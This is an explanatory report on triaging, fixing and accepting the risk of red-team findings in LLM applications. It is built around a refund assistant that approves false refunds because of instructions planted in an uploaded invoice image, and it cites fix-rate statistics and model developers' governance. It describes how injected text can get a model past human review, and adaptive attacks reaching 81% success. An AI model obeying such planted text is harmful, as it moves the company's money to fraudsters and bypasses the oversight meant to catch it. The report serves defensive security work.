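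Two flaws that Microsoft rated in 2026 fit the distinction between zero clicks and one. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft March 2026 Patch Fixes 79 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an Excel flaw rated Critical, CVE-2026-26144, that could make Copilot send data out of a company without the user doing anything. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a flaw rated Important in the Copilot app for Android that could expose data only if the user took some action.

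The entry on system prompts may surprise people who think of them as secret. Microsoft seems to have changed its mind, since its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the scale, listed prompt extraction among the new types of vulnerability. The current position is sensible as long as the prompt contains nothing valuable. A leak would matter much more if the refund assistant's prompt held a password, or if the refund limit existed only there. Even then, the better remedy would be to move the password or the limit out of the prompt.

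The scale has one serious gap for the retailer. Microsoft wrote it mainly around harm to other users, and the announcement puts an attack out of scope if it affects only the attacker. The doctored invoice takes money from the retailer rather than from another customer, so neither the Critical nor the Important entry for prompt injection clearly applies. TianPan.co's suggested scale, by contrast, rates a finding Critical if an outsider can trick an agent into an unauthorised destructive action, which includes transferring funds. One company could therefore rate the finding Critical while another leaves it off its list.

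A retailer needs its own severity scale that counts losses to the company. A finding might be rated high if an outsider can move money without a staff member's approval and no code limits the total. The doctored invoice would qualify if it worked often enough to be worth a fraudster's effort. The company's ordinary security scale may already cover some of this. Microsoft uses its AI scale together with its online services scale to judge reports about its consumer Copilot products, according to *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*.

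The retailer should write its rating scale before the test, because a team that has to fix a finding has a reason to argue for a lower rating. It should also avoid relaxing the scale when the number of reports grows. Microsoft (2026) said in May that people are finding more vulnerabilities, and finding them faster, but that it was not changing its bug bar or its criteria for requiring a fix.

An average success rate can hide a severe problem. The five attacks in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. CAISI warned against ignoring data theft just because it succeeded less often than the other attacks. For the refund assistant, the testers should report separate rates for approving a false refund, revealing another customer's order and producing an odd reply.

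### Who receives the report

A bug bar also determines who is told about a problem. Microsoft's scale gives security vulnerabilities a severity rating, which shows the security response team how urgent they are, while content problems get only a yes or no on whether Microsoft will investigate. Microsoft asks people to report issues that affect only the attacker to the relevant product team, like any other bug.

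Other companies divide findings differently. At OpenAI, third-party prompt injection goes to the safety bounty, while flaws that let users exceed their permissions go to the security bounty. The teams for both bounties triage reports to the safety programme and may pass them to each other, depending on scope and ownership.

The retailer could copy this by setting up one address for all reports and having someone from security and someone from the ML team read them together. The doctored invoice would go to security first, because someone is stealing money. A complaint that the assistant rejects Polish receipts would go to the ML team, with a copy to compliance in case it amounts to discrimination.

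Leaving content problems without a severity seems risky for a company whose customers rely on what its assistant tells them. A wrong dose from the online pharmacy's assistant could do far more harm than a stolen refund, but it would have no obvious place in a queue sorted by security severity. It might not even fit Microsoft's category for false information, which covers content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". The pharmacy should probably rate the severity of such findings by possible harm to patients, with a pharmacist's help.

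### Finding the root cause

"Prompt injection" is a correct label for the doctored invoice, but not a very useful one. Kroll found a prompt injection weakness in 92% of its AI security assessments, so a company that used only that label would record the same root cause in almost every assessment.

Text on an invoice could lead to a payment because of two weaknesses. The model followed the text, and the assistant could pay without any independent check. The finding therefore belongs under both prompt injection and excessive agency. According to Respan, a software vendor, these are separate entries in OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, dated 3 August.

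Another weakness in the retailer's design is that the model that reads the invoice also decides whether a person reviews the claim. An attacker who controls the model's answer can therefore avoid the review meant to catch the attack. The retailer could instead use ordinary code to choose which claims go to staff, based on facts the invoice can't change, such as the amount in the order record and the age of the account.

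Testers can separate these weaknesses by leaving the model out. OWASP recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the software that controls access to the tools. In this case, a tester would send the payment tool a refund request for an order that doesn't exist. If the tool issues the refund, the retailer has a problem that changing the model won't fix. If it rejects the request, the remaining weakness is narrower than first reported, and perhaps limited to real orders that don't qualify for a refund.

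Manual review also needs scrutiny. NCC Group's *AI security in financial services* argues that human review alone is not a security control, because reviewers were never trained to look for instructions that attackers hide in whitespace or images. NCC Group sells security tests, but the argument is sound. A tired employee who sees the assistant's summary "invoice verified" will probably click approve. The review screen should show the original image beside the order record and leave out the assistant's summary.

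### Opening separate tickets

The retailer needs a separate ticket for each piece of work. A single ticket called "fix prompt injection in refunds" would probably go to the ML team, which would reword the prompt, see the attack fail a few times and close the ticket. Nobody would add a limit to the payment tool.

| Ticket | Who does the work | Who answers for it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
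| Make the model less likely to obey text in an image | ML team | Head of ML | The success rate of attacks is below an agreed limit, and honest invoices still pass |
| Refuse automatic refunds above $20 in the payment tool's code | DevOps | CISO | Requests for more than $20, sent straight to the tool, fail |
| Alert staff to unusual runs of refunds | Security | Head of online retail | An analyst notices a planted attack in time to stop it |
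| Look for earlier refunds won in the same way | Security, with customer service | CISO | Staff have checked all stored invoices |

The last ticket is easy to forget. If the retailer keeps full conversations for only 30 days, the search can't go back further than that, so somebody should stop the automatic deletion on the day the finding arrives.

The head of online retail keeps the finding open until all four tickets have an outcome. Otherwise, each team could finish its work without anyone checking whether the fraud had stopped.

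TianPan.co warns that AI teams tend to label such findings "expected probabilistic behavior" and close them. The post recommends giving the AI team the same deadline as the software security team, but for mitigating the problem rather than retraining the model. This seems fair, because an ML team may be unable to retrain a model it rents from a supplier, but it can add a filter within days.

### How many clean retests are enough?

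Suppose the ML team changes the prompt and adds a classifier, and the testers then try the doctored invoice 50 times without success. The true success rate *p* could still be well above zero. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still produce *n* clean results one time in twenty. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, that means solving

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The exact answer is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. A simpler approximation is 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. It works for small *p* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

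| Retests, all clean | Rule of three | Exact upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Fifty clean retests therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 6%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 clean retests. Published papers sometimes use a slightly more cautious method. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks and found no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios when a policy gate controlled the agent. It reports an upper bound of 1.58%, while the rule of three would give 1.25%.

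A small retest can easily miss a problem that is still there. If the fix has reduced the attack's true success rate to 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts will all fail. With 300 attempts, that chance is about 0.2%, and testers should expect around six successes. If even one attempt succeeds, the rule of three no longer applies and testers should report the measured rate. Six successes in 300 attempts is 2%, with a plausible range from about 0.9% to 4.3%.

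The bound also covers only the kind of attack that the testers repeated. The retailer would learn a lot about Kroll's original image by trying it 300 times, but almost nothing about a differently worded one. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

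CAISI's experiment shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. The strongest existing attack succeeded against CAISI's agent 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target.

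A better retest would use many wordings and several invoices. With 60 wordings and five invoices each, the testers would still make 300 tries. But if the five tries with each wording tend to succeed or fail together, they have tested only about 60 independent cases, and the bound is closer to 5% than to 1%. Adding new wordings therefore improves the test more than repeating old ones. Someone who has seen the fix and is trying to beat it should write at least some of the new wordings.

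The testers should also run legitimate invoices through the new version. A classifier that rejects every image containing the word "approve" would stop many attacks, but it would also reject customers' legitimate invoices that are stamped "approved".

The $20 cap needs far fewer retests because it is ordinary code. A tester can send a few direct requests just below, at and just above the limit, then try to get around it by splitting a refund into several parts. *NetInjectBench* gives some idea of how much controls outside the model can add. Agents with no defence took unsafe actions in 82.5% of attack scenarios. The rate was 25.6% with safety instructions in the prompt, 10% with a second pass by an LLM judge, and 0% with a policy gate outside the model. Refunds are a different task, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same percentages.

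### Working out the remaining loss

The following figures are all invented, and the $20 cap is separate from the £200 limit in earlier examples. Fraudsters try the doctored invoice 500 times a month, each successful attempt costs the retailer $80, and 24% of attempts succeed. The expected monthly loss is

500 × 24% × $80 = $9,600

The ML team's fix cuts the success rate to 2%. DevOps then adds the cap, so any claim above $20 goes to a staff member.

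| Change | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | $80 | $9,600 |
| Cap only | 24% | $20 | $2,400 |
| Model fix only | 2% | $80 | $800 |
| Both | 2% | $20 | $200 |

The model fix only makes a loss less likely, while the cap limits its size. The head of ML is accountable for the fix and the CISO for the cap. The head of online retail consults both of them and compliance, then signs to accept the remaining risk of $200 a month.

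The retailer can also use the table to decide which change to make first. It is losing $9,600 a month, or about $320 a day. If the cap takes two days to build and the model fix takes three weeks, building the cap first saves about $240 a day for the 19 days until the fix is ready, or roughly $4,600. Switching off automatic refunds on the first day would save more, but every honest customer would have to wait for a refund.

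After the model fix, the cap is much harder to justify on these averages. It saves another $600 a month but also sends honest claims above $20 to staff. If each manual review costs $2, the cap saves money only if it adds fewer than 300 reviews a month. At 10,000 claims a month, that is 3%, and most shops surely have more refunds above $20 than that.

The argument for the cap is that the 2% could be wrong. If someone found a new attack that succeeded 81% of the time, as CAISI's best one did, the monthly loss would be $32,400 without the cap and $8,100 with it. The number of attempts could also jump if the attack spread online. The head of online retail therefore has to weigh a steady cost against protection from an occasional very bad month. Limiting the total that the assistant can pay out in an hour might be better, since it would rarely affect honest customers.

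The $200 estimate relies on guesses that fraudsters will respond to the cap by claiming $20 each time, that they won't try more often to make up the difference, and that staff will catch every larger false claim. The retest also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If it is 4.3%, the top of the plausible range, the expected loss is $430 a month with the cap and $1,720 without it. A risk owner should see these figures as well as the $200.

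### Closing the finding or accepting the risk

The ticket for the payment cap can close as fixed, because a tester can confirm that the payment tool refuses larger sums. The ML team's ticket can close once the rate is below the agreed limit, but the weakness will still be there. The finding as a whole therefore ends in a risk acceptance, and marking it "resolved" would mislead the next reader.

Compliance drafts the record and the head of online retail signs it. For the invented case, it might look like this:

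| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Text on an uploaded invoice can make the assistant approve a false refund |
| System as tested | Model version, prompt, tools, account permissions, temperature and thinking setting |
| Evidence | 6 successes in 300 tries, using 60 wordings, with the date and the tester's name |
| Expected loss | $200 a month, or $430 if the success rate is at the top of its range |
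| Bad month | $8,100, if a new attack succeeds 81% of the time |
| Who bears the loss | The retailer; honest customers with claims above $20 wait longer |
| Controls relied on | The $20 cap, the classifier and the alert on unusual refunds |
| Reasons | Ending automatic refunds would cost more than the fraud |
| Alternatives rejected | Manual review of every claim; a stricter filter that blocks honest invoices |
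| People consulted | CISO, head of ML and compliance, with any objections |
| Signed by | Head of online retail |
| Expires | 30 June 2027 |
| Stop condition | Switch off automatic refunds if confirmed fraud passes $1,000 in a month |

The reasons need the most care, because a later reader has to be able to tell whether they still hold. Kroll describes another client whose AI phone agent confirms callers' identities by asking about their past transactions, and can then reset their passwords. A successful injection could expose those transactions and let an attacker take over an account. Kroll still found the design in line with the client's risk tolerance, because human agents had used the same procedure for years.

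That reason is valid but weaker than it seems, because the same trick may work thousands of times on the AI agent, as with the refund assistant. If the client recorded "same process as the call centre" as its reason, it should also have recorded how many failed calls the system allows before it locks an account.

### What reopens an accepted risk

An expiry date catches slow changes, but some events should reopen the decision immediately:

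- The supplier releases a new model version, or the ML team switches to another model. As Anthropic found with Opus 5.5, an upgrade can be weaker against one type of attack even if it does well on the others.
- The assistant gets a new tool or wider permissions. If it can issue gift cards, a cap in the refund tool no longer limits the loss.
- Attack text can reach the assistant by a new route, such as email.
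- Someone publishes or reports an attack that works better than the ones in the retest.
- Fraud, or the number of attempts, rises well above the figures in the record.
- One of the controls in the record fails, or someone removes it.
- The head of online retail leaves. The successor should decide whether to sign again.

Prompt changes are harder to handle because they happen too often for the head of online retail to review the acceptance each time. The release pipeline could instead rerun the 300 attacks on every new prompt and reopen the acceptance only if at least 12 succeed, which would be twice the accepted rate. If the true rate is still 2%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of releases, or two or three times a year. If the rate has doubled to 4%, each run has a slightly better than even chance of reaching 12 successes, so the pipeline would probably detect the increase within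 a few releases.

When the security team adds new attacks to the pipeline, it should also bring back those the scope meeting set aside. For example, a limerick from the refund assistant is harmless while only the customer who asked for it can see it. If the retailer later lets the assistant post replies on its public social media account, the head of marketing may want to help decide whether the company still accepts that risk.

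## Why do so many findings stay open?

The doctored invoice case ended with a model fix, a payment cap and a signed acceptance. Most serious findings in LLM applications remain unfixed, at least among customers of the testing company Cobalt. Those customers had fixed only 21% of them, according to Cobalt's 2025 report on LLMs. Cobalt's 2026 figure is 38.4%, still the lowest for any type of test, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

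### Where the numbers come from

Cobalt's testers record each finding on the company's platform. Cobalt then removes customers' identities and passes the records to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, according to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, as well as the survey of 450 security staff that supplied the shadow AI figures.

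An outside analyst makes selective counting less likely, but Cobalt still has a commercial interest in the results because it sells security tests. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting 2025* (2025), one of its pages about the 2025 results, advertised 40% off LLM tests. However, the low fix rate could discourage some sales, since customers may wonder why they should pay to find weaknesses they won't repair.

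A finding counts as serious if both its likelihood and its impact are high or very high. In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, 32% of LLM findings were serious, compared with 13% of findings across all tests in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Testers assign these ratings, so part of the difference may come from how they judge an unfamiliar technology.

The 38.4% must come from at least 73 serious findings, because no smaller number gives that percentage. If there were only 73, the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 50%. Even 50% is far below the figure for APIs, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

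Some findings were also too new for anyone to have fixed, but this can't account for much of the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that 62% of serious LLM findings were still open at the time of analysis. LLM tests are a newer product than API tests, so more of their findings are probably recent. Yet even if a fifth of the serious LLM findings had arrived too late to fix, the fix rate among the rest would be only 48%.

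### Slower fixes, and more of them

The time to fix a serious LLM finding rose from 19 days in the first report, the shortest for any type of test, to 36 days in the second. Both figures count only fixed findings, so a team that closes two easy ones and ignores eight hard ones looks fast.

In the invented example below, two teams each have ten similar serious findings. Both first fix the same two easy ones at the same speed, and the second team then fixes two harder ones.

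| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Findings fixed | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Days taken | 17, 21 | 17, 21, 51, 90 |
| Median | 19 days | 36 days |
| Mean | 19 days | 45 days |

The second team did everything the first did, and more, but its average looks worse. Cobalt interprets its own figures this way, saying that teams fixed only the easy findings in 2025 and moved on in 2026 to weaknesses that required changing the architecture, working with suppliers or retraining a model.

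The two columns could also describe one team's ten findings, counted after one month and again after three. Cobalt began testing LLMs in 2022 and its 2026 data go back five years, so they probably include most of the LLM findings from the 2025 report, and customers have had an extra year to deal with them. Extra time raises both the share fixed and the average time to fix, even if no team has become more ambitious. Cyentia could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing the share of findings that customers fixed within, say, 90 days in each year.

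The 19 and 36 days are most likely both medians, though sources disagree. Cobalt's 2025 report on LLMs calls the 19 days a mean, but Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), which draws on the same tests, uses the same abbreviation (MTTR) for the median time to resolve. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) also gives medians. In 2026, Cobalt calls both figures medians, while Infosecurity Magazine calls them means. If the 19 days was a mean, the median for that year was probably lower, because a few slow repairs pull up a mean, and the rise to 36 days was steeper than it appears.

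Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, recommends a different measure, the half-life, in Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*. This is the time it takes to fix half of all findings, including those still open. Across all tests in the 2025 data, the median time to fix was 67 days, but the half-life was 3.2 years. For serious findings alone, the half-life was 104 days. In the example, both teams' half-lives exceed 90 days, which describes their situation much better than 19 or 36 days does.

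### What "unresolved" includes

Cobalt's *Finding States* counts a finding as "Fixed" only when testers retry the attack and can't reproduce it. Findings that the customer has decided to live with are marked "Accepted Risk" instead, so the 38.4% probably leaves them out. The word "resolved" could still include them, because Cobalt's *Pentest States* allows a test to close when the customer has accepted every finding and fixed none.

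If accepted risks count as unresolved, the other 61.6% includes both findings that nobody has looked at and findings that a risk owner has studied, contained and accepted. The doctored invoice would count as unresolved because the attack still works 2% of the time, even though the retailer handled it well. The payment cap might not count as a fix either, since a preview copy of Cobalt's glossary distinguishes remediating a weakness from mitigating it.

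The fix rate could also be overstated, because a short retest can miss an attack that still works. Cobalt could clear up much of this by publishing the share of LLM findings in each state. It could also correct its claim that two serious AI findings stay open for every one that customers fix, since its own numbers give a ratio of 1.6 to one.

### Four explanations

Even with these doubts, the gap between LLMs and APIs is large enough to need an explanation. People in the industry offer four main ones. The table below lists lack of skill and lack of authority separately because they call for different remedies.

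| Possible main cause | What the data would look like |
|---|---|
| The weakness is in a supplier's model | Companies that can retrain their own model fix more, and findings close when the supplier releases a new version |
| The team with the ticket lacks skill | The same team fixes more after training or outside help |
| The team with the ticket lacks authority | Findings that need two departments stay open longer than equally hard ones that need one |
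| Launch pressure | Findings from tests just before a launch stay open more often, including the easy ones |
| No complete fix exists | Even expert teams that control their own model leave the same kinds of finding open |

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, favours the first explanation. He told the press that the low rate is "largely attributable to issues within LLM models themselves", which security staff often can't fix. This must be true of some findings, but Cobalt's own figures limit how many. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of LLM findings in 2026, and Cobalt gives its severity as 34.4%. If this means that 34.4% of prompt injections were serious, then serious prompt injections made up about 13% of all LLM findings and 40% of the serious ones. Customers left 62% of serious findings unfixed. So even if they had fixed none of the serious prompt injections, about a third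 of the unfixed serious findings would be other kinds of problem.

Some of that third may also come from the model, such as a tendency to reveal sensitive data. But some probably comes from code that the customer controls, such as an application that doesn't check the model's output. Ollmann also advises companies to block the model's access to data, which a customer can do without the supplier's help.

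David C argued that prompt injection has no complete fix. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about suppliers, because in both cases the customer can't remove the weakness. Comparing fix rates between companies that control their own models and those that don't could help distinguish the two. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 36% of respondents said they hosted models internally, and 57% did in financial services. However, a company that hosts a downloaded model may be no better able to retrain it. The rise in the fix rate from 21% to 38.4% suggests that a fair part of the backlog was fixable, unless many findings were marked fixed only because the attack happened to fail on the retest.

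The evidence that findings stay open because teams lack skills is mostly what companies say about themselves. *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* (Bozdemir, 2025) reports on a survey of 99 customers of HackerOne, which sells security testing and employs Bozdemir. Of those customers, 38% said they lack the in-house resources to manage AI risk, and another third weren't sure they have the right skills. A skills shortage should ease as teams gain experience, which would fit the rising fix rate.

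There are better hints that authority matters, although they come from tests of all kinds. In Cobalt's *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), small companies fixed 81% of serious findings and took 27 days to do so, while large companies fixed only 60% and took 61 days. Large companies can presumably afford more experts, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference. Difficulty coordinating between departments is a more likely explanation, but Cobalt also points out that small companies tend to have newer and simpler systems.

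Who orders a test may also affect whether its findings get fixed. SecurityCareers.help's *Beyond the Scan*, an unsigned summary of the 2025 report, attributes the high fix rates for web and API tests partly to the fact that product and development teams often order them and want to act on the results. If the security team orders an LLM test but the ML team is assigned the ticket, the people who want the fix don't control the time needed to make it. This evidence is second-hand, but Cobalt presumably knows who ordered each test and could check.

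Launch pressure is real, but it would have to be much greater on AI products than on APIs to explain the gap by itself. Cobalt's 2025 report describes security teams that join a project late and face "immense pressure to approve deployments quickly", and in 2026, 97% of its survey respondents said they were adding AI to their software and services. But API teams have launch dates too, and they fix twice as large a share of their serious findings. The pressure should also ease after a launch, in which case findings would close late instead of staying open.

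Findings probably stay open partly because many prompt injections have no complete fix, and partly because divided authority delays fixes for much of the rest. It is hard to be very confident of this until Cobalt or a competitor publishes fix rates for each type of weakness. If customers fix unchecked output as rarely as prompt injection, the explanation lies more in how companies work than in the models.

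### Leaders and practitioners

Many companies set deadlines for repairs in service level agreements (SLAs). In the 2026 survey, 57% of security leaders said their organisation consistently meets these deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) adds that 77% of practitioners and 37% of executives find the deadlines hard to meet. The questions covered deadlines for all findings, including those unrelated to AI.

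Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) drew half of its respondents from leaders and half from practitioners, about 225 people in each group. With groups that size, the gap between their answers is far too large to be chance. It doesn't prove that any particular leader is wrong, because the leaders and practitioners may have worked at different companies. "Consistently" could also mean nine times out of ten to one person and every time to another.

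The test data fit the practitioners' view better. In 2025, three-quarters of organisations had deadlines of 14 days or less for serious findings, but in the 2026 data the median organisation took 39 days. A leader can miss this if the monthly report shows only the average time to fix. For the first team in the example, that report would show an average of 19 days while eight of ten serious findings were still open.

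Cobalt also reports that 78% of practitioners expect the security team to take the blame for an AI incident. The same article says automated scanners had missed a critical weakness at 78% of security teams. The match may be a coincidence, or one of the figures may be an error. If the first figure is right, most practitioners expect to answer for weaknesses that another team has to repair. That would give them a good reason to insist on written risk acceptances, which record that someone else made the decision.

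### Seventeen interviews in China

Fix rates don't show what people say to each other between the test and the repair. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI. They found the participants through social networks and referrals. The participants included employees who tested their own company's systems, engineers who doubled as testers, outside contractors, university researchers, a product manager and a risk management expert. More than half had less than a year's experience.

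The team used the first two interviews to improve the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled transcript passages separately and discussed their disagreements. The team then sorted the resulting 266 labels into themes, three of which describe ways an organisation weakens its own testing.

Ren and colleagues call the first theme resistance. Testing typically began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win. Another contractor's team broke into the system behind a weather prediction product and paused its sensors. The leadership at first thought the team's invented disaster reports might be good social media promotion, but later became furious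 and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

Inertia limits what testers think to try. One participant said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs where the developers expect them. Another participant's manager told testers not to reuse attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed them, which is the assumption a regression test is meant to check.

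The third theme, "mediocracy", means doing the minimum that regulators will tolerate. An engineer at an online shop said the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. At a social media company, each member of a team checked an AI system against an assigned list of keywords and had no wider goal to discuss.

The testers also had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

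These findings apply only partly to security testing, because much of the participants' work involved harmful content, in some cases lists of terms that Chinese authorities had helped to compile. Seventeen interviews can't show how common such pressure is, and the managers who supposedly applied it didn't get to give their side. Ren and colleagues didn't measure how many findings the companies fixed.

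The pressure against expensive late findings is probably similar everywhere, though, and the weather case was an ordinary break-in. The two most striking stories both came from contractors, so hiring outsiders doesn't solve the problem. Cobalt's customers would find it harder to make a finding disappear once testers have entered it on the platform, but they still pay for the test and help set its scope.

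The interviews are also a reason to be careful with Cobalt's fix rates. If a manager stops a test early, or testers hold back, the worst findings never enter the data and the fix rate goes up. A company that reports a better fix rate should also be able to show that its testers were free to look wherever they wanted.

### What might close more findings

Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) recommends that senior leaders set common deadlines for the security and AI teams, with a live display that leaders and practitioners can both see. A shared display is inexpensive and should narrow the gap in perception between the two groups, but there is no evidence yet that it gets more findings fixed. Deadlines alone have a poor record, since three-quarters of organisations already had a two-week deadline in 2025 and most missed it.

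In the most favourable comparison, organisations with a continuous testing programme fixed 45% of critical findings in under three days, while those that tested mainly for compliance fixed 10% that quickly. Cobalt sells continuous testing, and well-run companies may be more likely both to buy it and to fix findings quickly. A randomised trial would be hard to arrange, but Cobalt could compare how quickly customers fixed critical findings before and after they switched to continuous testing.

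A deadline for removing a weakness makes little sense when no complete fix exists. The retailer could set one date for containing the attack, such as seven days to introduce a payment cap, and a later date for the head of online retail to accept or reject the remaining risk. Both teams can meet those dates, so a missed one would indicate a real delay.

A joint budget would let the security team pay for some of the ML team's repair time, so that fixes no longer compete with new features. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. Cobalt says that the organisations that fix critical AI findings fastest have "better structure" rather than bigger budgets. In its 2026 survey, 83% of organisations reported growing security budgets, but only 52% of all findings were fixed, compared with 48% in the previous report. This is weak evidence against spending more on security in general, but it hardly bears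 on joint budgets, since a larger security budget doesn't necessarily buy any of the ML team's time. A company with many AI products could test the idea by setting up a repair fund for half of them and comparing how many findings are fixed in each half within 90 days.

Contract terms address dependence on suppliers. Cobalt recommends contracts that define who is responsible for securing AI components and how the parties will respond to incidents, along with evidence of the supplier's own testing. In its 2025 survey, half of the respondents wanted more regular reports from their software suppliers on how they find and prevent weaknesses, which shows demand for such terms but not that they work. A contract can oblige a supplier to reply within a week or publish attack success rates, but not to deliver a repair that nobody knows how to make. A medium-sized retailer also has little bargaining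 power with a frontier model company. The right to stay on an old model version until the new one has passed the retailer's tests may be more useful, and easier for a supplier to grant.

Ren and colleagues propose testing throughout development, when a change takes less work and fewer people have staked their reputations on the design. Their interviews support their account of the problem, but they didn't try the solution they propose. For the refund assistant, it could mean attacking a prototype before anyone writes the code that pays customers. A finding then might lead the team to put the payment limit in the right place from the start.

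Limits outside the model, such as the policy gate in the network management experiment, have better experimental support than any of these organisational remedies. But they may barely change a company's fix rate, because a finding stays open while a tester can still make the model misbehave. The company should therefore separately count the findings that these limits contain, to show what its security team has achieved.

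## How do the companies that build the models organise this?

A retailer that rents its model can't retrain it, and Cobalt's technology chief blamed much of the unfixed backlog on problems like this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all train their own models. When their testers find a weakness, the people who could retrain the model to fix it work for the same company.

Each of the four companies has published a framework for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. These risks are very different from refund fraud, but the frameworks also address who tests, who signs off and who can refuse.

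### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than at every release. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.

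The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same risks. This exception seems sensible because a company competing with rivals will find that argument tempting.

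The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, checks that the work has enough resources and receives reports that staff have broken the rules. That gives one person both accountability and authority, much like the officer who signs for systems at the US health agency CMS. But neither the approval procedure nor the officer's list of duties covers what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

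OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

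OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets Californian and European law. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons might no longer hold. The retailer's acceptance record for the doctored invoice also listed events that would reopen the decision.

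OpenAI's head of safety systems, head of preparedness, CISO, chief compliance officer and general counsel may each propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the update process. The framework doesn't set out which of them sit on the Safety Advisory Group. Outside experts may advise the group, but OpenAI doesn't promise to consult them on every model. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to work with its teams.

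Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan. The framework lists three councils that might approve the plan: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The list doesn't show which council makes the final decision. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to large deployments inside the company.

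Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, gives the decision to executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. It places the process under internal audit and board oversight, which is close to the three lines model.

| Company and date of document | Who tests | Who decides | Who stands above or outside the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own specialists, with outside parties as appropriate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, which must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
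| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Its own teams, with outside evaluators in some cases | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Board committee, which can delay a release |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its own teams | One or more councils | Governments, which it aims to inform of serious unmitigated risks |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Its own teams, with outside experts in some cases | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board |

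In all four companies, the people who make the decision work for the developer and probably benefit from a successful launch. The same was true of the retailer's head of online retail. But while the retailer bears most of the losses from a bad decision about refunds, a developer's bad decision about a model that can attack computer networks would mostly harm other people.

### Where security work meets safety work

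Inside a model developer, the security team mainly protects the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, logs access to them, and requires approval from several people as one of its access controls. It also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The safety team works on how the model behaves in use, such as whether it refuses to write an attack program.

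Each team's work can fail because of a gap in the other's. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers that screen the public version, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Protecting the weights doesn't prevent misuse if anyone with an account can talk the model into helping. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that people won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

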